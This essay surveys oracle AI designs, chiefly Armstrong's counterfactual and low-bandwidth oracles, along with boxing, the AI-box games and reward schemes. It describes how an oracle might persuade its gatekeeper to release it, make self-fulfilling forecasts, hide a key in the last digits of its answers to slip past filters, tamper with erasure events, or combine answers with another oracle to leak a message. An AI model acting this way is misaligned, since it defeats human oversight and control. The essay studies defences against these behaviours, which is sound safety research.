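# Counterfactual Oracles and the Return of Oracle Design, 2016–2019

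## Oracle AI and the objections it had met by 2014

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. People take any further step, such as building a bridge, selling shares or giving a patient a drug. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits the name to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The proposal responded to the worry that a machine far more capable than its makers, with goals slightly different from theirs, might be impossible to correct once it could act freely. If it could only answer questions, perhaps nobody would need to get its goals exactly right.

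By the mid-2010s most safety researchers had concluded that limiting an AI to answering questions was not enough to make it safe, because answers also change the world. Between about 2016 and 2019, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and several others returned to oracles with designs intended to remove the AI's motive to influence people through its answers. The best known is the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded for accuracy only when no human reads its answer. In 2019 Armstrong ran a public contest for questions to put to such systems. Earlier objections to oracles shaped these designs.

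Armstrong had been a sympathetic critic of Oracle AI. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he argued that oracles were worth pursuing because people would largely agree on what a safe one is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a freely acting AI around their own values, and each would think the others' machines dangerous. But they would all describe a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is far shorter than a full account of anyone's values, so Armstrong inferred that a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to build than a safe free agent, though he warned readers not to take the measure too literally. Later in the paper, however, he thought that writing a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the system can prefer the higher ones) under which an oracle is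 provably harmless was not much simpler than doing so for an agent.

Boxing, an older and cruder idea, means confining an AI so that it can affect the outside only through a controlled channel. Armstrong pictures a machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with no limbs and little control over anything that moves. The cage might sit in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper is willing to set off. Writers of the time often treated boxed AIs and oracles as the same thing, and Armstrong himself gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common name for an oracle. But a boxed AI can have any goal, so it is an oracle in the stricter sense only if its goal is to answer questions.

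The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the dangers of advanced AI. One complaint, which a reader reposted for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no utility that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, which the driver can take or ignore.

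Karnofsky had also sketched how a much more powerful tool might work. The program would go through the possible actions one at a time, predict the outcome of each, score that outcome by what the user asked for, and keep the best action so far. It would then print the highest-scoring action with an explanation of the predicted consequences, whereas an agent would carry that action out.

### Reward, loss and episodes

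The later designs use a few terms from machine learning. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples paired with the right answers. Engineers might train it to guess a day's rainfall from a morning barometer reading, using ten thousand past mornings' readings and the rain that fell by each evening. The loss measures how wrong a guess was. With squared error, a common choice, a guess of 4 millimetres on a day when 7 fell has a loss of (4 − 7)² = 9. Training repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to lower the average loss.

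Reinforcement learning doesn't require a set of correct answers to train a system. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, which is higher for better results. A program learning draughts might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Over many games, training makes it more likely to choose moves that tend to lead to wins, even though nobody labels individual moves as right or wrong.

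An episode is the period over which the system's reward counts. For the draughts program, that could be one game, so it would gain nothing by losing one game to lull its opponent before the next. For an oracle, an episode is one question, its answer and its reward, and the designers want the system to give no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

The more important difference between the two kinds of training is whether the system's output can affect the outcome. Reward and loss themselves differ only in sign, since a forecaster's reward can be defined as minus its squared error. In the weather example the rain had already fallen, so no guess could alter it, whereas a move in draughts changes the board. An oracle that forecasts next month's events for people who will read the forecast fits neither case neatly, because its output is a guess that can also influence those events.

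### Talking its way out

The best-known objection to boxing is that a sufficiently clever AI would persuade its human gatekeeper to let it out. Yudkowsky had heard many people reply that they could simply keep saying no, and in 2002 he offered to test this. He would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper, talking over a private text channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper held out. According to his page on the games, Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so that July, with $20 at stake.

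After the second game he wrote a fuller set of rules, and he says he had followed the AI player's rules from the start. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything of real-world value. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI, so a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous device has not lost. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both consent.

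Yudkowsky played three more games, for stakes that ran into thousands of dollars. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reports that he won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped. It is hard to conclude much from three releases in five games. Outsiders cannot examine the arguments that worked, Yudkowsky played the AI every time, and his results got worse when the stakes rose. Gatekeepers may be harder to persuade when real money is involved, but with so few games the decline might mean nothing. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games do undermine the confidence of people who were sure that no argument could persuade them to release the AI.

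Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the subject its first long scholarly treatment in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They reviewed the available methods of control and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. In a companion paper, Armstrong explains the worry about persuasion by comparing the oracle to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people working together at high speed. Such a system could offer a world without poverty or disease, tailor its arguments to each listener, and exploit rivalries within the institution that guards it. It could also hand over useful technology with a flaw that no human inspector would catch.

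Limiting an oracle's output helps somewhat. An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need far longer to manipulate anyone. But Armstrong points out that even such short answers could push human affairs in a chosen direction, and that each additional question gives the system another chance to pass on a hidden message.

### The motive to be accurate

In the discussion that followed Karnofsky's 2012 essay, several readers argued that an oracle would not be safe merely because it had no wish to escape and cared only about giving correct answers. An oracle selects the prediction most likely to prove correct, and a powerful one can also model what will happen once people have read that prediction. It therefore has a reason to issue self-fulfilling forecasts, even harmful ones. It might also steer people towards asking easier questions later.

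Suppose an oracle forecasts a bank's share price a month ahead, and its reward is minus the square of its error. If it forecasts 100, and forecasts of that kind typically miss by 10, it can expect a reward of about −100. But if publishing a forecast of 0 would start a run that reliably ruined the bank, the price would fall to 0 and the oracle would earn 0, the highest possible reward. The oracle therefore has an incentive to forecast 0, because its reward for an accurate forecast is the same whether it foresaw the ruin or caused it.

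One reader gave a blunter example, which Yudkowsky took up. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The oracle tells him that he will inevitably die soon, so he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. The fault here is that the oracle is scored on the outcome rather than the forecast, but in both cases the reply scores well because of how the listener responds to it.

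One participant doubted that a predictor would behave this way unless engineers deliberately designed it to, since an ordinary predictor estimates what will happen without accounting for how its own output affects its score. Another answered that the system's output is one more fact about the world, and that the system has plenty of data on it, so a general-purpose predictor might take it into account without any special design. They could not settle the question because nobody had built such a machine. Someone also suggested, as a remedy, asking for the prediction that would be accurate if a random event caused the answer to be thrown away, which is very nearly the counterfactual oracle proposed some years later.

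Armstrong had a related worry that reinforcement learning would teach an oracle social engineering. If people reward an oracle for answers they like, it gains most by modelling the people who give the rewards.

### Searching for answers and searching for actions

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky disputed the idea that a system becomes safe by only making suggestions. He argued that showing someone a plan and carrying it out look much alike inside the machine, however different they sound in English, because each needs a model of the world, a way of generating plans and a standard for choosing among them. Even "describe the consequences to the user" is less reassuring once formalised, for example as an instruction to choose whatever output brings the user's beliefs closest to reality, because a program following that instruction is choosing actions for their effect on a person.

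In Karnofsky's sketch, the program checked every possible action. No real planner can do that on a hard problem, and even route-finding software relies on shortcuts. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers needed some thirty years, and a good deal of new mathematics and code, to show that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. To outdo humanity at problems like this, an oracle must do original research and write programs itself, and its answers will depend on how it searches as well as on the question. People may be unable to check those answers. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as promised. Requiring the plan to be understandable only adds another criterion to the search, and a misleading explanation may meet it as well as a true one.

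The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* entry summarises a more general version of the argument. An oracle could believe many things, few of them correct, so some process must pick out the correct ones, and any such process is an optimiser with a goal. The argument is weaker against the objection that this goal is harmless, because it establishes that an oracle contains a search but not that the search will manipulate anybody. An example in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) does show how a search can go outside the limits its designers had in mind. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds designs by trial and selection, to produce a circuit that oscillates. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

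Yudkowsky objected that choosing an oracle of Karnofsky's sort would take the same specialised safety work that Karnofsky hoped it would make unnecessary. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he accepted that such an oracle might turn out to be the best plan.

### Operators and competitors

An oracle could also work as its designers hoped and still do damage. Chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares oracles with "genies", which carry out one command and wait for the next, with "sovereigns", which act on their own over long periods, and with tools. Bostrom finds oracles attractive because designers can fully apply both boxing and control over the system's goals. But truthful answers to the right questions could give the oracle's owner enormous power, perhaps a lead that no rival could overcome, and the owner might not have the common good in mind. The design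 also offers little protection against a foolish operator. Armstrong adds that an economy might gradually come to depend so heavily on its oracle that nobody would dare to switch it off, whatever it did.

Another objection was that oracles would lose out to systems that act on their own, because an oracle has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to develop as a tool because most software naturally offers suggestions. Yudkowsky thought this plainly false, and cited car engines that adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs that place orders within microseconds. Other participants in the 2012 debate concluded that companies that keep a human in the loop will lose business to those that don't. Bostrom stresses that a general intelligence could profitably do a wide range of work in a modern economy, so it is unlikely that everyone would settle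 for a restricted system.

No reward scheme will make an operator wise or stop a rival firm from building something faster. Manipulative answers and self-fulfilling forecasts looked more tractable, because both arise when a system gains something by influencing people with its answers. Armstrong had described part of a remedy in 2010, called "utility indifference", which adjusts a utility function so that the system is indifferent to the consequences of one chosen random event. He remarked in the companion paper that this might make an oracle indifferent to the explosives packed around it or, more interestingly, to the effects of its answers on humans. He did not develop the idea there, and an oracle indifferent to everything about its answers would have no reason to make them good. The remaining question was whether one could remove the motive to influence people without removing the motive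 to be accurate.

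## The counterfactual oracle: reward only when no one reads the answer

Armstrong's solution was to reward an oracle for accuracy only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. On those occasions the answer can't influence anyone, so the oracle can do well only by forecasting well. The rest of the time, the oracle receives a fixed reward, whatever it wrote, before people read the answer.

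### From indifference to oracles

The design grew out of Armstrong's work on indifference. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the guard before defecting. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, without anyone having to understand the rest of its goals.

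Suppose a quantum measurement X sets off the explosives if it comes out 1 but not if it comes out 0. Among all possible futures that share the same history up to the measurement, let U₁ be the AI's average utility where X = 1 and U₀ its average where X = 0. Armstrong replaces the utility u with u − U₁ + U₀ when X = 1 and leaves it unchanged when X = 0. If the AI averaged 2 after an explosion and 10 otherwise, the correction would add 8 to the utility of every future with an explosion. Both averages would then be 10, and the AI would gain nothing by changing the odds of an explosion.

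This correction isn't enough for an oracle, because an AI that gains nothing by changing how the measurement comes out can still gain by influencing what happens afterwards. If X determined whether people read an oracle's answer, the oracle would still gain by influencing them whenever they read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a stronger technique called effective disbelief. An agent convinced that a coin always lands tails would bet on tails at any odds. So would an agent that knows the coin may land heads but receives the same fixed reward whenever it does, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two agents behave alike if they cannot affect the probability of the event. An oracle that gets a fixed reward whenever people read its answer should therefore behave as if nobody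 will ever read it, even if it knows that people usually do.

The oracle proposal changed over about two years. Armstrong's *Three Oracle designs* (July 2016) presented the abstract of a first draft. The designs were the "Counterfactually Unread Agent", the "Verified Selective Agent" and the "Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent", though he said they might need better names. He considered all three safe as long as people followed the protocols, but thought only the first two could survive a slightly imperfect implementation.

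By November 2017 the third design was gone. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) presented only two designs, the counterfactual oracle and an "on-policy" oracle that picks its answer from a short list. A revision in June 2018 added Xavier O'Rourke, of the Australian National University, as co-author and renamed the second design the low-bandwidth oracle.

### A pessimistic model

Nobody knew how powerful an oracle might become or how well people would resist its arguments, so Armstrong's model assumes the worst about both. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent. Its box never fails physically, but some argument would convince Alice, the person asking the questions, to let the oracle out. If she does, the oracle receives the maximum possible reward. A design that is safe under these assumptions doesn't rely on the oracle failing to find the argument or on Alice resisting it.

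Persuasion is hard to model mathematically, so the 2017 version replaces the argument with a secret key, K, and adds an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees everything Alice sees. The oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns the key. Eve can also stand for the part of Alice's mind that is open to manipulation. Alice knows neither the length of the key nor the length of the winning argument, so she can't cap the oracle's answers just below the dangerous length.

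She can run automatic tests on an answer before she looks at it. Those tests should catch a message that begins "Hey, Eve! Key follows now", but unless they are perfect, a clever enough oracle could find wording that gets past them and that Eve can still decode. Hiding the key this way might take a long message, so Armstrong treats the difficulty of concealment as further uncertainty about the length of the key.

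### What happens in an episode

The counterfactual oracle depends on events happening in a particular order:

1. Alice states her question as a quantity F whose value a machine can look up later, such as a bank's share price at the close of a given day.
2. The oracle produces a number, o, and the system stores it inside the box.
3. A random event decides whether anyone will see the answer. Armstrong calls the case in which nobody will see it the erasure event, E, and gives it a low probability.
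4. If E happens, the answer never leaves the box. An automatic system waits for the value of F, takes it from a source fixed in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The episode then ends.
5. If E does not happen, the oracle immediately receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read the answer.

One reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's online announcement of the work, thought the oracle could get around this by answering every question with the key K. However frequent the erasures, Alice would eventually read it, and the oracle would collect its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the oracle's episode ends before Alice reads anything. If she reads K, the oracle's reward is already fixed at 0, and a later escape cannot raise it.

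The reader then asked whether Armstrong was just assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward, so in theory they can make it cover a single episode and, if the oracle needs training, train it one episode at a time. This is a fair answer about what the reward covers, but it leaves open whether a trained system would end up caring only about that reward, a question that later became a large dispute.

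### Why the best answer is the one nobody affected

Armstrong has the automatic system score the stored answer with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting its true expectation, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error between the outcome F and the forecast o. If μ is the expected value of F, the expected score is −Var(F) − (μ − o)². The forecaster can't change the variance, so it does best by reporting o = μ, which makes the last term zero.

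Some scores that look just as reasonable don't have this property. Suppose a share will be worth 0 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, so its expected value is 60. If the score is minus the absolute error, a forecast of 60 has an expected score of −48 and a forecast of 100 has an expected score of −40, so the forecaster would say 100. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected scores are −2,400 and −4,000, so 60 scores higher.

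Armstrong gives a general recipe for proper scoring rules. Take any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and let g′ be its slope. The score is

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

Replacing F with its expectation μ gives the expected score, which is the height at μ of the line tangent to the graph of g at o. Because g is bowl-shaped, this line lies below the curve everywhere except at o. The expected score therefore reaches its maximum, g(μ), only when o = μ.

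With g(o) = o², the recipe gives F² − (F − o)², which is minus the squared error plus F². Armstrong notes that the oracle has no influence over F², so both rules encourage the same forecast. That holds only if nobody reads the answer, since a scoring rule alone can't stop an oracle from manipulating people. If the oracle could affect F, a perfectly accurate forecast would score F² under the recipe's rule and 0 under the squared-error rule, so the recipe's rule would give it a reason to bring about large outcomes.

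The erasure event supplies the missing protection. Let I_E equal 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if it is not. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Let ε be the probability of erasure. The reward is 0 if someone reads the answer, so the expected reward for any answer is ε times its expected score after an erasure. Since the oracle can't affect ε, it can raise its expected reward only by choosing an answer that scores better when erased.

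After an erasure, nobody has seen the answer, so it cannot have changed F. The expected value of F is then the same whatever the oracle wrote, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). The condition attached to the proper scoring rule therefore holds, and the best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. A smaller ε lowers the expected reward but doesn't change which answer is best.

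The earlier example, in which publishing a forecast of 0 would ruin the bank, shows the effect. With the same squared-error score and a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, forecasting 100, with a typical miss of 10, gives an expected reward of −100/100 = −1. Forecasting 0 would still ruin the bank if people read the answer, but the reward is then 0. When the answer is erased, the price stays near 100, so a forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 10,100. Its expected reward is −10,100/100 = −101, so the oracle should forecast 100.

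This arithmetic also shows why the oracle must not be able to influence the random event. With squared error, the oracle usually gets a negative reward when its answer is erased and always gets 0 when people read it. An oracle that could tamper with the random event would therefore gain by preventing erasures. If a different scoring rule gave erased answers a positive reward on average, it would gain by causing them.

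People read most of the answers, and once they act on them, E(F | E) may no longer be the right forecast. This is useful for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that people will go on to prove wrong. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would lose reward if its warning worked. But the counterfactual oracle does not tell an investor what the price will be after everyone has seen the forecast. Researchers are still working on that question. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) starts from the fact that people who act on a reported probability can change it.

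### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tested the idea on a small simulation of 26 companies, named A to Z. The program draws each company's profit from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average profit is 23 for company A, 22 for B, and so on down to −2 for Z. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and its task is to predict the profit of a randomly chosen company.

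If the prediction is erased, the profit stays at b, the value the program drew. If Alice reads a prediction o, the profit becomes 0.7b + 0.6o, so a higher prediction produces a higher profit. The network learns only from episodes in which the prediction was erased.

For a company with b = 6, a well-trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6. This is exactly right if nobody reads the prediction, but if Alice reads it, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the prediction is 1.8 too low. To be right after publication, the oracle would have to predict 10.5, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o.

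A system that kept correcting itself against published results would drift towards that number. A first prediction of 6 would produce a profit of 7.8. Predicting 7.8 next would produce 8.88, and predicting 8.88 would produce about 9.53. The gap between prediction and profit would shrink at each step as the prediction approached 10.5. At 10.5 the forecast would be accurate, but 4.5 of the profit would come from the forecast itself.

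Armstrong remarks that, unless the profit is 0, the oracle can never predict the final profit correctly once people know its prediction. This is true of an oracle that reports what the profit would be if no one read its prediction, but it is too strong as a general claim. In the example, 10.5 is a correct prediction, and every other company has a corresponding number.

He plotted two errors during training. The first is the difference between erased predictions and the profits that followed, and it falls as the network learns. The second is the difference between published predictions and the profits they helped produce. It starts lower than the first, because even a random prediction moves the profit closer to it, but it never drops below a certain minimum.

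The squared error on published predictions starts lower than the error on erased ones but levels off higher, and simple arithmetic explains both. An untrained network outputs roughly 0, so it misses a company's profit by b when the prediction is erased and by only 0.7b when it is published. Its squared error on published predictions therefore starts at about half the other. Once the network has learned each company's average profit m, it misses the published result by 0.3m, plus 0.7 times the random variation in that company's profit. The average of m² over the 26 companies is 166.5, so the squared error on published predictions should level off at about 0.09 × 166.5 + 0.49, or 15.5. The error on erased predictions can't fall below about 1 because of the random variation. The minimum for published predictions depends on the size of the profits, and would be between 19 and 20 if the averages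 ran from 25 down to 0.

The experiment confirms that a network can learn E(F | E) from erased episodes alone, and that its published predictions will then be wrong by a predictable amount. It is weak evidence about manipulation, because Armstrong wrote the prediction's influence into the simulation as a fixed formula, and a network this simple cannot plan for how a reader will respond. The network learns only from cases where its output changed nothing, so its training closely resembles ordinary supervised learning. Armstrong later concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that the counterfactual approach could work without a reward function.

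### Conditions for using it

The derivation relies on what happens after an erasure, so most of the precautions concern those rare occasions. The automatic scorer must find F without help from anyone who has seen the answer, so Alice has to define F carefully and completely beforehand. Armstrong considers letting her supply some or all of the score herself, but warns that this would take great discipline, because she would have to enter the values dispassionately without knowing the prediction. If the stored answer could influence the scorer or its source of data, the oracle would again have an incentive to choose its answer for the effect it would have. Later critics questioned how secure such a scorer could be.

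After an erasure, Alice must also wait until the question resolves and the oracle receives its reward before she asks the question again. Suppose the first oracle's forecast of the share price is erased and she puts the same question to a second oracle, whose answer she reads. Traders act on that answer and the price moves. The first oracle's score now depends on the moved price, so its best forecast is no longer the price in a world without a published forecast. Since the oracle prepares every answer as if it will be erased, asking again after the rare erasures would distort the answers she reads the rest of the time.

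If she does get to read the answer, she can start another oracle at once, because the first one's episode is already over.

A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested avoiding the wait by having the oracle assume that all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong was doubtful. With n questions, the oracle would be answering for a world in which n erasures happen in a row, which has probability εⁿ. If ε is 1 in 100, three in a row has a one-in-a-million chance. Alice would probably be very frustrated by then, and her odd behaviour in that unlikely world would shape all the oracle's answers. He preferred to make erasures rarer. But for a system that learns from erased episodes, as the one in his experiment did, halving ε would double the number of questions needed for the same amount of training.

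The design's safety also depends on the oracle optimizing for only one episode. If that assumption fails completely, Armstrong concedes that no safety is left, since oracles could leak the key a little at a time. If the oracle gives only a very small weight to later episodes, he suggests that Alice limit the number of digits in the answer. With squared error, moving a forecast away from its best value by 0.0001 lowers the expected score after an erasure by only 0.00000001, so an oracle with many decimal places could hide a message in the last few and lose almost no reward. A shift of a whole unit lowers the expected score by 1. Rounding therefore forces the oracle to give up more of its present reward to send a message, though how much still depends on how rare erasures are.

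### Asking which team would do best

To get the probability of an event, Alice can let F be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, because the expected value of F is then the probability. She can also ask several questions at once and add up the scores. The design's main practical advantage over an oracle that must choose from a short list is that it doesn't limit the amount of information in an answer.

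She might also ask which team is most likely to win a league, and with what probability. The oracle then names a team and gives a probability, and the scorer checks whether that team won. The choice of scoring rule matters more here. Suppose the favourite has a 40% chance and the weakest team has a 1% chance. If the score is minus the squared error, an honest probability has an expected score of −0.24 for the favourite and about −0.01 for the weakest team. The oracle would name the weakest team, because it can be nearly certain that the team will lose.

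Armstrong avoids this by requiring the function g in his recipe to be increasing as well as convex. An honest probability p has an expected score of g(p), so more likely outcomes have higher expected scores. With g(p) = p², which is increasing between 0 and 1, the expected score is 0.16 for the favourite and 0.0001 for the weakest team, so the oracle names the favourite.

The question of which team would do best if given the job is harder, because only one team will get it. Armstrong says that the design can handle conditional expectations, and the same derivation shows what this requires. Suppose Alice has ten research teams and asks for a forecast of the result each would achieve if she funded it. After an erasure, a lottery picks one team to do the work, and the scorer checks only that team's forecast. Each forecast affects the reward only when its own team wins the lottery, so the best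 forecast for each team is its expected result given an erasure and funding. When there is no erasure, Alice reads all ten forecasts and funds the team with the highest.

Every team Alice asks about must have some chance of winning the lottery. If a team could never receive the money after an erasure, the forecast about it would not affect the reward, so the oracle could write anything. The selection should also be random. If Alice chose the team herself after an erasure, she might fund some teams only when she had good news about them, and the forecasts for those teams would be too optimistic.

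Conditional questions therefore require real commitments. With ten teams and an erasure rate of 1 in 100, Alice must be willing to fund a randomly chosen team about once every hundred questions, even if she suspects it is the worst of the ten. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a later variant that moves the erasures into the model the system uses for planning, so none have to happen in the real world.

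## The low-bandwidth oracle: choosing from a short list of answers

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance. Its reward depends on what readers do with the answer, so its safety rests on limiting how much information the answer can carry. A counterfactual oracle can write answers of any length because its reward does not depend on the people who read them.

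*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), the revised version of the oracle paper, keeps the pessimistic assumption that some message would get the oracle released. A low-bandwidth oracle would still send that message if it could, but it can only choose from a short list of answers that doesn't include it.

### The list and the reward

The list is L, and it contains |L| answers. The most extreme version contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would free the oracle. For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

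People can also write the answers themselves. The amount of information in the oracle's choice then depends on the number of answers, not their length. A choice among 32 ten-page plans carries 5 bits of information, because five yes-or-no choices are enough to single one out.

In the paper's main example, L is a list of companies on a stock exchange and the question is which stock will do best over the next week. The oracle names a company, people read the name and act on it, and a week later they check how all the stocks performed. The reward is

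R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the chosen company and r(o) is its rank, counting the best performer as 1. With five companies, the oracle gets (5 − 1)/4 = 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second, then 0.5, 0.25 and, for last place, 0.

This formula favours a good average rank, which doesn't quite match the question. Suppose one company has a 40% chance of coming first and otherwise comes last, while another always comes second. The first company has an expected reward of 0.4 and the second company 0.75, so the oracle would choose the second, which never wins. A reward of 1 for first place and 0 for anything else would match the question better.

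The reward matters this much because the list defines only part of the question. With the same five companies and a reward that rose with r(o), the oracle would look for the worst stock. People could describe the reward in a message sent with the list, but Armstrong and O'Rourke think a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work it out without being told. That would allow goals such as "We'll know it when we see it", but the oracle's success would then depend on predicting what its judges will like. Armstrong had earlier raised the same worry about rewarding oracles with human approval.

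### Why the reward must end with the episode

A list of harmless answers offers little protection if the oracle maximizes its total reward over many questions. It could then give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Eight hundred yes-or-no answers carry 800 bits, enough for a hundred characters of ordinary text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

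The counterfactual oracle has the same requirement, but its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. A low-bandwidth oracle's episode has to include the time when people act on the answer, because the reward depends on the result. In the stock example, the oracle can gain from anything its choice causes during that week. With a question about a ten-year investment, it could gain from ten years of effects.

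### Questions that publication doesn't spoil

The safest questions are those where the answer doesn't affect the outcome. If the oracle has to pick which of five cities will get the most rain next week, picking Bergen won't change how much rain falls there.

Many useful questions fail this test, so Armstrong and O'Rourke define a weaker condition. They add a blank answer, written ∅, which stands for the oracle saying nothing. A question is "top answer preserving" if

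argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where both sides range over the answers o′ in L, and argmax means the answer with the highest value. The left side is the answer that would deserve the highest reward if the oracle stayed silent. The right side is the answer that earns the highest reward when the oracle actually gives it. If the two match, publication may change the outcome but not the best choice, and a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one, without any erasures.

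Suppose stocks A, B and C would rise by 4%, 3% and 1% if the oracle said nothing, and traders push up whichever one it names by half a percentage point. If it names A, A rises by 4.5% and comes first. If it names B, B rises by only 3.5%, which is still less than A's 4%. The forecast moves the market, but A remains the best answer, so the question qualifies.

If being named adds 5 points, whichever stock the oracle names will win, even C, which would rise by 6% against A's 4%. All three choices earn a reward of 1, so the oracle's choice no longer indicates which company was doing well. If C is also a small company whose price reacts most reliably to publicity, a realistic oracle would choose C, even though C would have done worst if the oracle had said nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke call questions like this the worst ones to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome more than it describes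 it.

People can find it hard to know in advance which kind of question they are asking. In the example, they would need to know both the effect of publicity and the gap between the leading stocks, but the gap is much of what they wanted the oracle to tell them.

### Judging an answer against a random one

Research projects have no obvious score comparable to a stock price. If a foundation funds only the project an oracle recommends, it may not know afterwards whether the result was good for a project of that kind. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did, which can be an entirely subjective judgement.

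If the judges give the oracle's project 7 out of 10 and the random one 4, the reward is 3. The oracle still does best by naming the project it expects the judges to rate highest. But the random project gives the judges something to compare with, and subtracting its score cancels out luck that both projects share, such as a good year for the whole field. In *Contest*, the 2019 announcement of his competition, Armstrong describes a simpler version in which the oracle gets its reward if people judge, after a year, that its team has done better than the random one. Like the stock ranks, that rule favours a steady performer over a gamble with a higher average.

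This comparison costs more than the counterfactual oracle's lottery because the low-bandwidth scheme funds a random project every time, while the lottery funds a random team only after an erasure. The comparison also can't distinguish a better project from one that impresses the judges more, although not telling the judges which project the oracle picked would remove one source of bias.

### Two oracles with five bits each

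Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle then has only 32 possible outputs, all of them harmless, but together they can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, which nobody has shown to be safe.

According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the danger depends on whether people can check the first half of the answer separately. If engineers are looking for a fault in a cable with 1,024 numbered segments, one oracle can name a block of 32 segments. The engineers test the block, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking a second oracle for the exact segment. But if the 1,024 answers are drug formulas and only a complete formula can be tested, people can't reward the first oracle until the second has answered.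 Each oracle could then supply half of a message that persuades people to release them both, and both would receive the maximum reward. They wouldn't need to communicate if each could work out the same message independently.

Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem when people can check each half in turn, which seems slightly too optimistic. The first oracle no longer has a reason to prepare a dangerous message, but the second still decides which of 32 complete 10-bit messages people receive. If one of those happened to be dangerous, the second oracle would have a reason to choose it.

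### How much a short list guarantees

Suppose people picked an answer at random from a list of m answers and followed it, with a probability p of disaster. Even an oracle that always chose the worst answer couldn't raise that probability above m × p, because a random draw would pick the worst answer one time in m on average. If p is one in a million, the limit is 1 in 50,000 for a list of 20 answers and about 1 in 1,000 for a list of 1,024. This guarantee doesn't depend on how intelligent the oracle is.

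Limiting the oracle to a short list does not control how it steers people within that list. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes two test environments for language models that illustrate this. In one, a guide who can see a whole maze tells an explorer with only a local view to go up, down, left or right. Each recommendation carries only 2 bits, but the guide can still mislead the explorer at every turn. In the other, an adviser who earns commissions recommends one investment product a month, knowing returns and risks that the investor can't see. Every product is on an approved menu, but the adviser can still choose the one that pays the highest commission.

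The experimenters can label a direction in the maze as deceptive because they know the shortest paths. People who consult an oracle about research projects don't have the correct answers to compare against, so they have to make sure beforehand that every project on the list would be acceptable. This is a stricter standard than being willing to pick one at random, because a random draw from a thousand projects would almost certainly miss a single disastrous one, while an oracle might pick it every time.

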